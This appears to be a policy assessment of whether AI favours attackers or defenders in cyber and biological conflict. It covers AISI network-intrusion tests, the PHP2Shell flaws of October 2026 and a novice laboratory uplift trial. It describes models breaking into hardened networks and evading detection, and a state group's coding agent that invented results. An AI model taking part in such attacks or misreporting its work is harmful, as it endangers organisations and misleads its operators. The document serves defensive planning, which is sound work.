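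This affects where to spend the next million pounds. Suppose that, out of 100 flaws, each side finds 90 and the defender patches half of those it finds. If the defender's search became perfect, the number of flaws the attacker could use would fall from 49.5 to 45. Raising patch deployment to 95% instead would cut it to about 13. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that organisations often take much longer to install a patch than its developer takes to write it.

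If early access to a restricted model lets a defender find 90% of flaws while the attacker still finds 50%, then by the same arithmetic the attacker has about seven usable flaws at 95% patch deployment and 27.5 at 50%. Early access therefore helps an organisation much more if it can install repairs quickly.

Several assumptions could change the result. For example, Lohn contrasts independent, random finds with the possibility that the two sides use similar models and find the same flaws. If their finds overlapped completely, the attacker would have only 100p(1 − q) usable flaws. At p = 0.5, that is 2.5 flaws with 95% patch deployment, compared with 26 in the table, but it is still 25 with 50% deployment.

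The number of flaws may not stay at 100 either, because AI helps people write more software. With 95% patch deployment, the attacker's usable flaws fall from 26 to 13 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the total number of flaws doubled in the meantime, the attacker would again have 26 usable flaws.

The average matters less to an attacker who needs only one flaw, since 13 would do as well as 26. The difference would matter to an attacker who needs a particular kind of flaw or a chain of several. The example also leaves out time. In practice, q should count only patches installed before the attack. Timing would matter even more in biology, where countermeasures may take months to produce.

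### Eighteen arguments and how to test them

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do, and considered how AI might change each. He did not tally them, and concluded that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer. A planner can still ask which arguments matter most and what evidence would settle them.

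The best argument for defenders is probably that they design the networks under attack. They choose what to connect and which software to run, and they can disconnect anything too dangerous to expose. Following even one American security guide, at almost 500 pages, is a lot of work for a small hospital's staff, but AI could help them configure their systems as well as a large company does. However, the common view is that the best attackers can get into even well-configured networks, often through flaws that nobody else knows about. Much therefore depends on whether those flaws run out. A planner could test this by giving the same fully patched program to each new generation of models. A steady fall in the number of serious flaws they find would favour the defenders.

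Defenders can also use more computing power than intruders, because they can run a large model on their own network and give it all their data. An intruder has to use a small model on the victim's machine or send data to a larger one elsewhere, which risks detection. This limit does not apply to work attackers do on their own computers, such as searching open-source code for flaws. Testers could run the same simulated attack with and without the restrictions of a closely monitored network. If the attacker did almost as well under those restrictions, the defenders' extra computing power would give them little advantage.

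Attackers usually have to get past several layers of defence, each of which may expose them. AI could speed up both sides, so the planner should compare how long intruders take to reach their goal with how long defenders take to detect and remove them. The number of attempts matters too. A gang that makes 100 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, can expect two successes. If better defences halve the chance to 1% but AI lets the gang make 500 attempts, it can expect five successes.

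There are also many more defenders than attackers, and defenders can warn one another. After an attack on one hospital, all the others can learn what to block. The planner should find out how many successful attacks used a method already detected elsewhere. If most did, warnings are arriving too late or hospitals are not acting on them.

The most familiar argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need to succeed only once. Lohn imagines a defender that finds and blocks a million methods of attack, and a weaker attacker that finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one method outside the million. If 1.1 million methods existed and the attacker's thousand were a random sample of them, about 91 would work. If the defender had found everything that the weaker attacker could find, none would. Researchers could estimate the overlap by taking flaws that criminals exploited before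 a patch existed and checking whether the defenders' models find them in the same code. They should also check how often a failed attack exposes the attacker's tools, because failure does attackers little harm only if it reveals little.

Attackers can also choose their victims, so an average across all hospitals may be misleading. If AI improved protection at the 90 best-protected hospitals out of 100, the average would rise while a gang moved on to the other ten. A planner should track those ten separately and see whether they are catching up.

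Defenders have to keep their systems working while they protect them. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines, so a hospital has good reason to test an update before installing it. Attackers can tolerate more failures. Lohn sees more scope for AI to speed up testing patches than writing them. A shorter wait between a patch's release and its installation, without more outages, would be evidence of faster testing. Of all the attackers' advantages, their tolerance for failure most directly affects q in the illustration, and therefore whether better search helps the hospitals at all.

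Shared software can also let an attacker harm many victims at once. If developers use the same few AI models to write code, the same mistakes may appear in unrelated products, although developers could tell the models to vary their designs. Researchers can check for repeated mistakes by comparing the flaws in products built with the same model.

Defenders may gain from AI first and attackers later, the reverse of the order that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. Lohn suggests that fairly modest AI could do a great deal of routine defensive work, while expert-level AI attackers might often beat even expert-level AI defenders. The two accounts are compatible, because Garfinkel and Dafoe consider how much each side searches and Lohn considers how skilled its AI is. Much of the present danger also comes from weaknesses that routine work could fix. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski,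 2026) reports that AI-assisted campaigns so far have exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services.

### Errors in measuring the balance

Many tests cover only the attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a full attempt cost about £65, but that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect. This weakness does not lower a model's score when the test has no defenders. A fairer test would give defenders AI tools as well and measure how often they stop the intruder in time.

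Forecasters make a similar mistake when they extend the attackers' trend and assume that defenders won't adapt. The essay *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance. It would be wrong to predict a large rise in assassinations from the rifles alone, because bodyguards can change their methods too. But adapting costs money. If hospitals had to double their security budget to keep the number of successful attacks steady, the balance would have worsened even though that number had not changed.

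Benchmark scores are easy to mistake for results in the field. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that AISI and CAISI tested in July 2026, scored 32% on a test of 41 recent flaws in V8, a browser component. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it did not manage to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, for any of the 41. The best closed models did so for about 20 on average. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average but finished the attack only once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off safeguards on the closed models, so those scores may overstate what an ordinary customer could get from them.

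Accounts of real attacks can mislead in the same way, because automating most of the work does not mean that most of the attacks succeed. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The campaign had about thirty targets, but only a few intrusions succeeded, and the agent invented some results, which its operators had to check.

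Large differences near the top of a percentage scale can also look small. A filter that stops 99% of attacks scores less than one percentage point below one that stops 99.9%, but it lets ten times as many through. Counting the nines in a reliability figure would make the difference clear. Fogelson and colleagues discuss this count as one of the measures with no upper limit. The hospitals should choose the measure that reflects how many attacks they can survive.

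Published breaches are an incomplete record of cyberattacks. Valeriano thinks that enough breaches become public for researchers to build good databases, and that wargames can supply further evidence. Slayton replies that companies and governments hide many breaches, and that intruders rarely reveal the failed attempts that preceded a success. The published cases therefore make attacks look cheaper and more successful than they are, even though they undercount breaches. An organiser of a US National Security Agency exercise told Slayton in 2015 that his team did not count attempts because recording them would have distracted the attackers. Testers can now avoid that problem by automatically logging every action of an AI attacker. The organiser's other objection, that exercises are too artificial to be good evidence, still applies.

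AI may also change which attacks become public. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with the developer, so attacks with open models are probably underrepresented among the known cases. Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that AI companies announce dangerous models partly to attract attention and investment. A planner would get a more reliable count by asking the same sample of hospitals every year to report all the attacks they detect, including those that failed.

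Finally, defensive spending is a poor measure of defence. A hospital that buys tested backups will reopen its emergency department sooner after an attack than one that spends the same amount on a monitoring system nobody watches. Lohn notes that large defensive budgets, which some people take as evidence that attack is cheaper, may instead make damaging attacks harder, and that having so many buyers encourages suppliers to compete and improve. Budgets also omit burdens such as the time staff lose to passwords and inconvenient procedures. Estimates of what attacks cost are also unreliable, since those Lohn compiled for an earlier study differed by a factor of about a million.

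## Worked example: cyber attack and defence

Most public data on AI and cyberattacks do not separate hospitals from other victims. An assessor can therefore start with the wider contest between intruders who use AI models and organisations that run ordinary networks and websites, and return to the hospitals at the end. The intruders win if they take control of a system before its owner repairs it, and partly succeed if the owner has to switch it off.

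### The attacking side

AISI gives models short, self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a system. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

AISI also estimates task horizons for cyber work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that staff timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. At an 80% success rate, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a task horizon of 16 minutes.

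In November 2025, AISI estimated that the task horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a 36-month budget, the task horizon would grow to about 23 times its initial length at the slower rate and about 200 times at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether their results are part of a new, faster trend or a single jump.

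Leaving out any one model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A bigger problem is that the newest models exceed the range that AISI's tasks can measure, by an unknown amount. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, a newer version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a simulated industrial control system.

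Ten attempts is a small sample. If nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them nearly one time in five. The industrial result is somewhat better evidence of progress, because every earlier model had failed that test.

In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a much harder network than the 32-step one. AISI had left weaknesses in the 32-step network for the models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the network as that of a fictional research company, with separate areas for office work, administration and research, and protective software on its machines. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had taken five months to design,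 build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

The typical GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, so the newer model was nearly three times as fast and about 60% cheaper. (The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its quickest run.)

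AISI lists several reasons for caution about the result. It had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and the machines lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the network's settings gave the models better starting access than AISI intended. Nobody was responding to alarms. But AISI calls the result a lower bound, and a bigger budget or a human steering the model might have improved it.

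Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could get into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks.

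OpenAI reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra by applying its own safety policy. The policy rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it rated the model "Critical". It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

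The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and an outsider cannot tell from it alone which condition the model met. Irregular, a security company, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but recorded no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. AISI and Irregular evidently set different standards for a hardened system, so a planner should ask what protections each test included.

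Irregular also tested whether the models could avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra did better at attacking networks and finding flaws. Nobody was watching AISI's networks, so in a hospital with someone on duty to respond to alarms, the difference between the two models might be smaller than it was on Zero Energy.

Documented misuse looks less dramatic than the test results. Few intrusions succeeded in the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The Jakarta Post mentions later AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a translated email to an automated break-in, so counting such cases is a poor way to measure how much the models contributed.

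Gangs will probably have comparable models of their own soon. Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity during 2027. If AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag holds, they would arrive between January and April 2027, counting from Astra's release in September 2026.

### The defending side

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether AI systems could find and repair software flaws without human help. It planted flaws in widely used open-source programs and gave points for finding and fixing them. By DARPA's count, the systems in the August 2025 final found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for such flaws.

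DARPA's $152 covers only part of the cost of defence, so its closeness to the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to break into Zero Energy doesn't show that attack and defence cost about the same. A system in DARPA's contest had finished its work when the patch passed the organisers' checks. Outside a contest, the program's maintainers also have to accept the patch and every user has to install it, and most of the defender's cost may come from these later steps.

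British government pilot programmes have fixed more than 1,000 flaws in official systems. These repairs are more useful evidence than a contest score because they were made to systems in use. To judge how far the programmes changed the balance between attack and defence, an assessor would also need to know how many flaws remain open and how long each repair took.

Defenders may get more out of the same model than an intruder does, because they can show it their own code. The security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Defenders can also use models to check their system settings. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers used frontier models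 to look for insecure settings on their own research platform.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to widen this advantage by restricting who can use their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives defenders fuller access to its models' cyber abilities than the public gets.

Defenders found 10,000 or more flaws with Mythos Preview, but that count does not measure how many they closed. Somebody has to confirm each flaw before anyone repairs it. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) shows how finders and maintainers can divide that work. An engineer scanned other people's projects and produced a demonstration of each suspected flaw. The projects' maintainers, nearly all of whom were supportive, then had to decide which were security problems, which were ordinary bugs and which were false alarms.

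By the autumn, the people doing such checking had far more of it to do. The number of flaws disclosed in 2026 was on course to be roughly double the previous year's record, according to Vanguard's *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). After July, PHP's security team published 15 flaws in its software and dealt with over 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

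### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers announced two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The press called them PHP2Shell. They are a good test of the head start because we can follow them from discovery to repair and afterwards.

#### Who found them, and how long the repair took

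The fullest account of the discovery is *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT. In 2024, a developer contracted by the PHP Foundation, which funds much of the language's maintenance, noticed signs of one of the flaws. Nobody knew of a way to exploit it, so more obvious problems took priority. The proposed fixes could have broken existing programs, and the developers could not agree on one.

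In July 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP's code. On 11 August it reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reported another way to exploit the flaw on 24 August.

Press reports describe the discoveries by Calif and OpenAI as independent, but Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) says that OpenAI had paid for Calif's audit and that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Wiz used the same model and one from Google. This fits Lohn's suggestion that people with similar models will find the same flaws. If attackers use those models too, a defender who searches first will find many of the same flaws, but will not have long to repair them.

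The models also did not work alone. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes a security consultant who says that a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. Information Age's *Govt sites go down after AI finds 'critical' PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that, according to Wiz's researchers, exploiting the flaws took a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve", and AI made it much easier.

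The repair was released on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. Mythos and an OpenAI tool called Daybreak Red helped confirm the reports and reproduce the attacks, while a small number of people assessed the findings and chose the repair. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* counts one full-time employee at the Foundation (its executive director) and 14 mostly part-time contractors. The Foundation called the two-year delay a "structural failure". It now plans to let developers settle such disputes by majority vote and to involve its leaders earlier.

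#### Why governments switched off their websites

The developers had planned to publish the repair on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online, so the developers brought the release forward to the 21st. That evening, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The next morning, a company with an advance copy of the repair released it more than six hours early, which gave attackers a chance to study it before most users could install it.

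Fastly's *PHP2Shell* gives an hour-by-hour timeline. The company first saw a scanning tool named after the flaws about ten hours before the official release. By the time of the release, it had seen such tools in use at more than 100 internet addresses, although about a third of the traffic it recorded up to midday on 22 October was labelled by its senders as defensive.

For most of a day, website owners knew that a working attack existed but had no official fix. The US National Security Agency told organisations to install the update immediately or disconnect. Many governments disconnected first. The National's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026) lists closures in Britain, Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Finland, the Czech Republic and Japan. Many Dutch hospitals also took their websites down.

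Most of the organisations that took their websites offline did so as a precaution. German and Finnish officials knew of no successful attack, and a British minister said that the disruption to government services came mainly from the protective measures. Even the Dutch and Australian cybersecurity agencies took their own sites offline, and the Australian site carried the agency's advice on the flaws. Attackers had caused an international disruption with very few break-ins. A hospital can treat patients without its website, but taking its patient records system offline would be a much harder decision.

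#### Who installed the repair

After almost a week, only about a quarter of the PHP services that revealed their version were running a patched one. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that the security company Censys counted 11.2 million patched services and 32.5 million that were still vulnerable. About 4.3 million services updated on each of the first two full days, but by the following Monday the daily number had fallen to about 346,000.

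Much of the delay came from old software. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, a German account of the same data, breaks the figures down by version.

| PHP version | Services on a repaired version, 26 October |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | almost 75% |
| 8.4 | about 64% |
| 8.3 and 8.2 | just under 50% each |
| 8.1 and older | no ready-made update |

About 24 million of the 43 million services were on version 8.1 or older. For some of these, PHP's developers published corrected source code that a skilled administrator could use, but no finished release. Administrators could fix only about 8.8 million of the vulnerable services by installing an update. Patch deployment among services on supported versions was therefore about 56%, more than twice the overall figure.

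The count probably overstates the danger, because some Linux distributors patch old versions without changing the version number, but it leaves out 58 million services that hide their version. More than half of the installations ran unsupported versions, which were too old for a normal update. The Censys figures put the share at 56%, and Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) puts it at 73%.

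Some owners of newer systems could not act quickly either. Small organisations often rent space on a shared server, and those that did had to wait for the company running it to install the update. The Business Times' *Government websites in Europe go dark as software flaw sparks security scramble* reports that WordPress, the most popular program for building websites, could not install the repair through its own automatic updates. Other teams installed the update but could not confirm that they were safe, because the version numbers were unreliable. Those who had updated promptly had to update again within the week, when PHP's developers fixed another flaw in a component that PHP uses.

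@IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable in early November, so about 37% had been patched after two weeks. If that rate were typical for serious flaws, better search by both sides would mostly help attackers, as in the illustration with 100 flaws.

#### Whether exploitation followed

Attackers tried to exploit the flaws, and a few succeeded. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts on 17 October, three days before the known leaks and four days before the repair. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Someone may have leaked them earlier or found them independently. On 26 October the American cybersecurity agency CISA added both to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

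That same day, the security company Dream reported break-ins at 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. It blamed Chinese hackers and said some victims had links to the US government. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026), the attackers combined PHP2Shell with another flaw, public since May, and took full control in under 15 minutes. The manufacturer confirmed attacks on devices whose management pages were open to the internet, a setup that security agencies advise against.

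The mass break-ins that many people feared did not happen. Three weeks after the repair, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed successes. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that Palo Alto Networks' research team withdrew an early claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government.

The attack's unreliability is a better explanation than quick repairs, which cannot be the main reason because 29 million servers were still vulnerable after two weeks. The attack depended on the server's PHP version, memory and setup, so one that worked on one server often failed on the next. The security company Kaspersky found that attackers had selected only 240 targets from about 19,000 devices.

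This protection may not last. Trail of Bits, another security company, says it has an unreleased version of the attack that works reliably on ordinary servers. If a criminal builds the same thing, the owners of old systems will be exposed. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, particularly where the attackers wanted to spy rather than demand a ransom.

### Asymmetries

The people who found the PHP flaws, the people who repaired them and the people who had to install the repair worked for different organisations. Calif had money from OpenAI and one of its best models, while the Foundation had 14 contractors. A hospital with an old booking system may have had no ready-made update and nobody who could build one from source code. An intruder has to coordinate with far fewer people, and can start work as soon as someone publishes something useful.

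The PHP case also supports Lohn's point that attackers can tolerate more failures than defenders. The Foundation's developers had to check every mistaken report, and they spent months on the repair partly because a faulty fix could have broken websites around the world. AI makes both attacks and reports easier to produce, but it does less to reduce the work of deciding which changes are safe.

Searching your own code gives you less of an advantage if the code is open source than if it is private, because outsiders cannot read private code without stealing it. PHP's code is public, so an attacker could have given it to the same model at any time. Defenders had the advantage because someone paid for a thorough search and the finders kept quiet for ten weeks.

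Unplanned variety helped the defenders. Millions of servers had slightly different settings, which made them harder to attack as well as harder to maintain. Models are getting better at the painstaking, repetitive work of adapting an attack to each server. AISI saw this in Zero Energy, where the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. This protection will therefore probably weaken sooner than most of the others.

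Defenders can also disconnect. Governments did so in October and probably prevented some break-ins, though nobody can say how many. Each disconnection is more expensive than the last, and with disclosures doubling in a year, governments may face the choice more often.

### The trend and two ways to read it

AI models clearly became better at attacking networks during 2026. In April, the best model sometimes broke into a weakly protected network. By December, two models had broken into a hardened network in every completed run. The tests differed, so the results don't give a single growth rate, but the success rate was higher on the later test even though it was harder.

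There is no comparable series for defence. DARPA's contest was a single event with 2025 systems, and the Censys figures cover one pair of flaws. An assessor can still make a rough estimate of what defenders must do to keep up. If the number of urgent repairs doubles and the staff stays the same size, each repair has to take half as long just to stop the backlog from growing. A doubling of disclosures also has a benefit, because attackers can no longer use a flaw in secret once a defender reports it. If nobody updates a system, however, disclosure mostly helps attackers find its flaws.

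Some people conclude that AI favours attackers until organisations replace their old systems. The best evidence for this view is the roughly 24 million services for which PHP had no ready-made update. Better search cannot help their owners unless somebody replaces the software. The attackers' speed also supports this view, since Dream's intruders needed 15 minutes and the NCSC now advises organisations to install patches within hours. The strongest evidence against it is that most of the vulnerable PHP servers were apparently not broken into in October.

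Others argue that defenders gain because they can search their own code first. The PHP case also supports this view, since companies working with the developers found and reported the flaws two months before anyone is known to have attacked them. The 71 days from Calif's report to the repair were also shorter than the four-month diffusion lag that a cautious planner would assume. With that lag, a gang that had to wait for an open-weight equivalent of GPT-5.6 Sol would have got it after the developers had repaired the flaws, but could still have attacked the old servers.

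GPT-5.6 Sol is a further point in the defenders' favour. It helped to find what a former head of the NCSC called apparently the most serious vulnerability in five years, but it failed every attempt on Zero Energy. With this model, at least, the skill defenders needed to search code arrived before the skill attackers needed to break into a hardened network. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had both skills, so the gap was short.

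The two views are mostly about different defenders. The optimistic view fits a company that writes software, employs people to repair it and can push updates to its customers, while the other fits an organisation that runs old software written by somebody else. Most hospitals are closer to the second kind of defender because they depend on suppliers for at least some of their equipment.

### Judgement

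We can be highly confident that AI models got much better at attacking unattended networks in 2026. AISI, Irregular and OpenAI all measured large improvements, and AISI has no commercial reason to exaggerate.

It is much less certain that attackers have gained on organisations that keep their systems up to date, monitor them constantly and can install an urgent patch within a day. The evidence is about even, and confidence should be low because AISI's public tests had no security team trying to stop the model. Irregular's detection figures suggest that such a team could still make a large difference.

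For hospitals that depend on old systems, the balance has probably moved towards the gangs, and it will probably move further in the first half of 2027 as open-weight models approach the level of GPT-6 Astra. We estimate about a 75% chance that this is right. The old PHP servers and the expected open-weight models support this view. The estimate is not higher mainly because few break-ins have been confirmed, but also because patching data from hospitals themselves is lacking.

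The cause appears to be slow patching and old equipment more than a failure to find flaws. Three companies reported the PHP flaws within two weeks of one another, but two weeks after the patch came out, most of the vulnerable servers still lacked it. The 75% estimate should fall if AISI repeats Zero Energy with a staffed security team and the team usually wins, or if a survey of hospitals shows that they install urgent patches within a few days. It should rise if criminals start breaking into large numbers of the PHP servers that remain unpatched.

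## Worked example: biological attack and defence

An AI company can release a model in a day, but a government that orders a new laboratory or vaccine factory waits years for it. Nobody can protect millions of people overnight in the way that software developers can send a repair to millions of computers.

In this example, a small group without state backing wants to start an outbreak, and a national government defends against it. The group wins if the disease spreads beyond the government's ability to contain it, and partly succeeds if people fall ill in only one place. An attack by a hostile state would need a separate assessment.

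### A trial with novices

A model's answers are only part of what an attacker needs. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) say in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the risk also depends on the user's expertise and intent, access to laboratory tools and materials, and the safeguards in place. To find out how much AI helps, researchers therefore have to watch people work in a laboratory.

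*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run between June and August 2025, of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

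The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The comparison is weak because there were so few successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A very large effect is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

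The other results lean towards some benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, which would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 8.7%. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight because the researchers had not planned it before seeing the results.

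Some of the difficulty came from tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models also gave wrong answers in one of the harder tasks, and novices often cannot recognise a wrong answer. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The trial is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The newest models in it, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in its last weeks, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with their successors. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

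The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. A group working in secret would have to obtain everything itself and complete the whole process without being caught. The success rates of 5% to 7% are therefore probably higher than novices would achieve outside the trial, even if the uplift from newer models is greater than 1.4.

Other accounts of the evidence sound more alarming. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds did significantly better with AI. Both accounts can be right, because most of the earlier public trials tested written plans or the ability to find information, and a better plan helps an attacker only if someone can carry it out.

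### What the laboratories' thresholds mean

AI companies have to decide what to restrict before such trials are finished. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the first threshold as reached and judged that the model had not crossed the second. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

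A company can judge that a model has reached a threshold without having seen a novice succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that their models would give novices meaningful help. This is a sensible standard for releasing a product, since proof might come only from an attack. But a planner should not read "threshold reached" as a measured rise in the number of people who could make a weapon.

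The thresholds also do not cover every relevant tool. Chan and colleagues argue that the methods used to train general-purpose models to refuse dangerous requests work poorly on specialised biological models. In August 2026 the research institute RAND published nine measures against AI-enabled biological weapons. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, was more worried about open-source biological tools and data than about drug companies' proprietary ones. She also said that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Her thresholds may differ from Anthropic's, so her statement does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's.

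Safeguards on a closed model also give defenders only limited time. Nobody knows the diffusion lag for biology, but even if it were two years, several of the most useful defences would take longer to build.

### Four defences

Companies that make DNA to order can check the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. One company can probably install screening software within months. A government that wants every seller to use it has to pass a law, enforce it and persuade other countries to do the same, which is likely to take years.

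Screening of DNA orders is incomplete, and the usual measure, the share of orders screened, can overstate the protection it gives. If sellers screened 95% of orders, an attacker could still look for a seller in the other 5%. Governments should therefore count the sellers that do not screen, and use authorised test orders to find out whether the rest stop suspicious requests. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) prioritises both checks before DNA synthesis and enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment. AI can help staff judge what an unfamiliar sequence might do, but it cannot make sellers in other countries screen their orders.

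**Early detection.** Health services find outbreaks by testing patients and looking for traces of disease in places such as sewage. They can add tests at existing laboratories fairly quickly, but building a new national facility takes years. In June 2025 Britain announced a £1 billion National Biosecurity Centre that is due to open about eight years later, in the 2033–34 financial year, according to Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng xây dựng trung tâm*.

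The most useful measure of coverage is the number of days between the first infections and the first alarm, both on average and in the worst-monitored region. A count of laboratories does not show how long that delay is. AI can pick out unusual patterns in test results, but people still have to collect the samples. Earlier detection is one of the first aims of Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for which the government has committed £100 million, as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports.

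**Protective equipment and cleaner air.** Masks, filters and air disinfection work even when nobody knows which pathogen is spreading. A government can buy masks in months when factories have spare capacity, but in a pandemic every country wants them at once. For example, a hypothetical hospital group with 10,000 staff needs two masks per person a day and expects normal supplies to resume after 100 days, so it needs a stock of two million. If it can buy only 10,000 a day, building that stock takes 200 days, so it must start before the outbreak.

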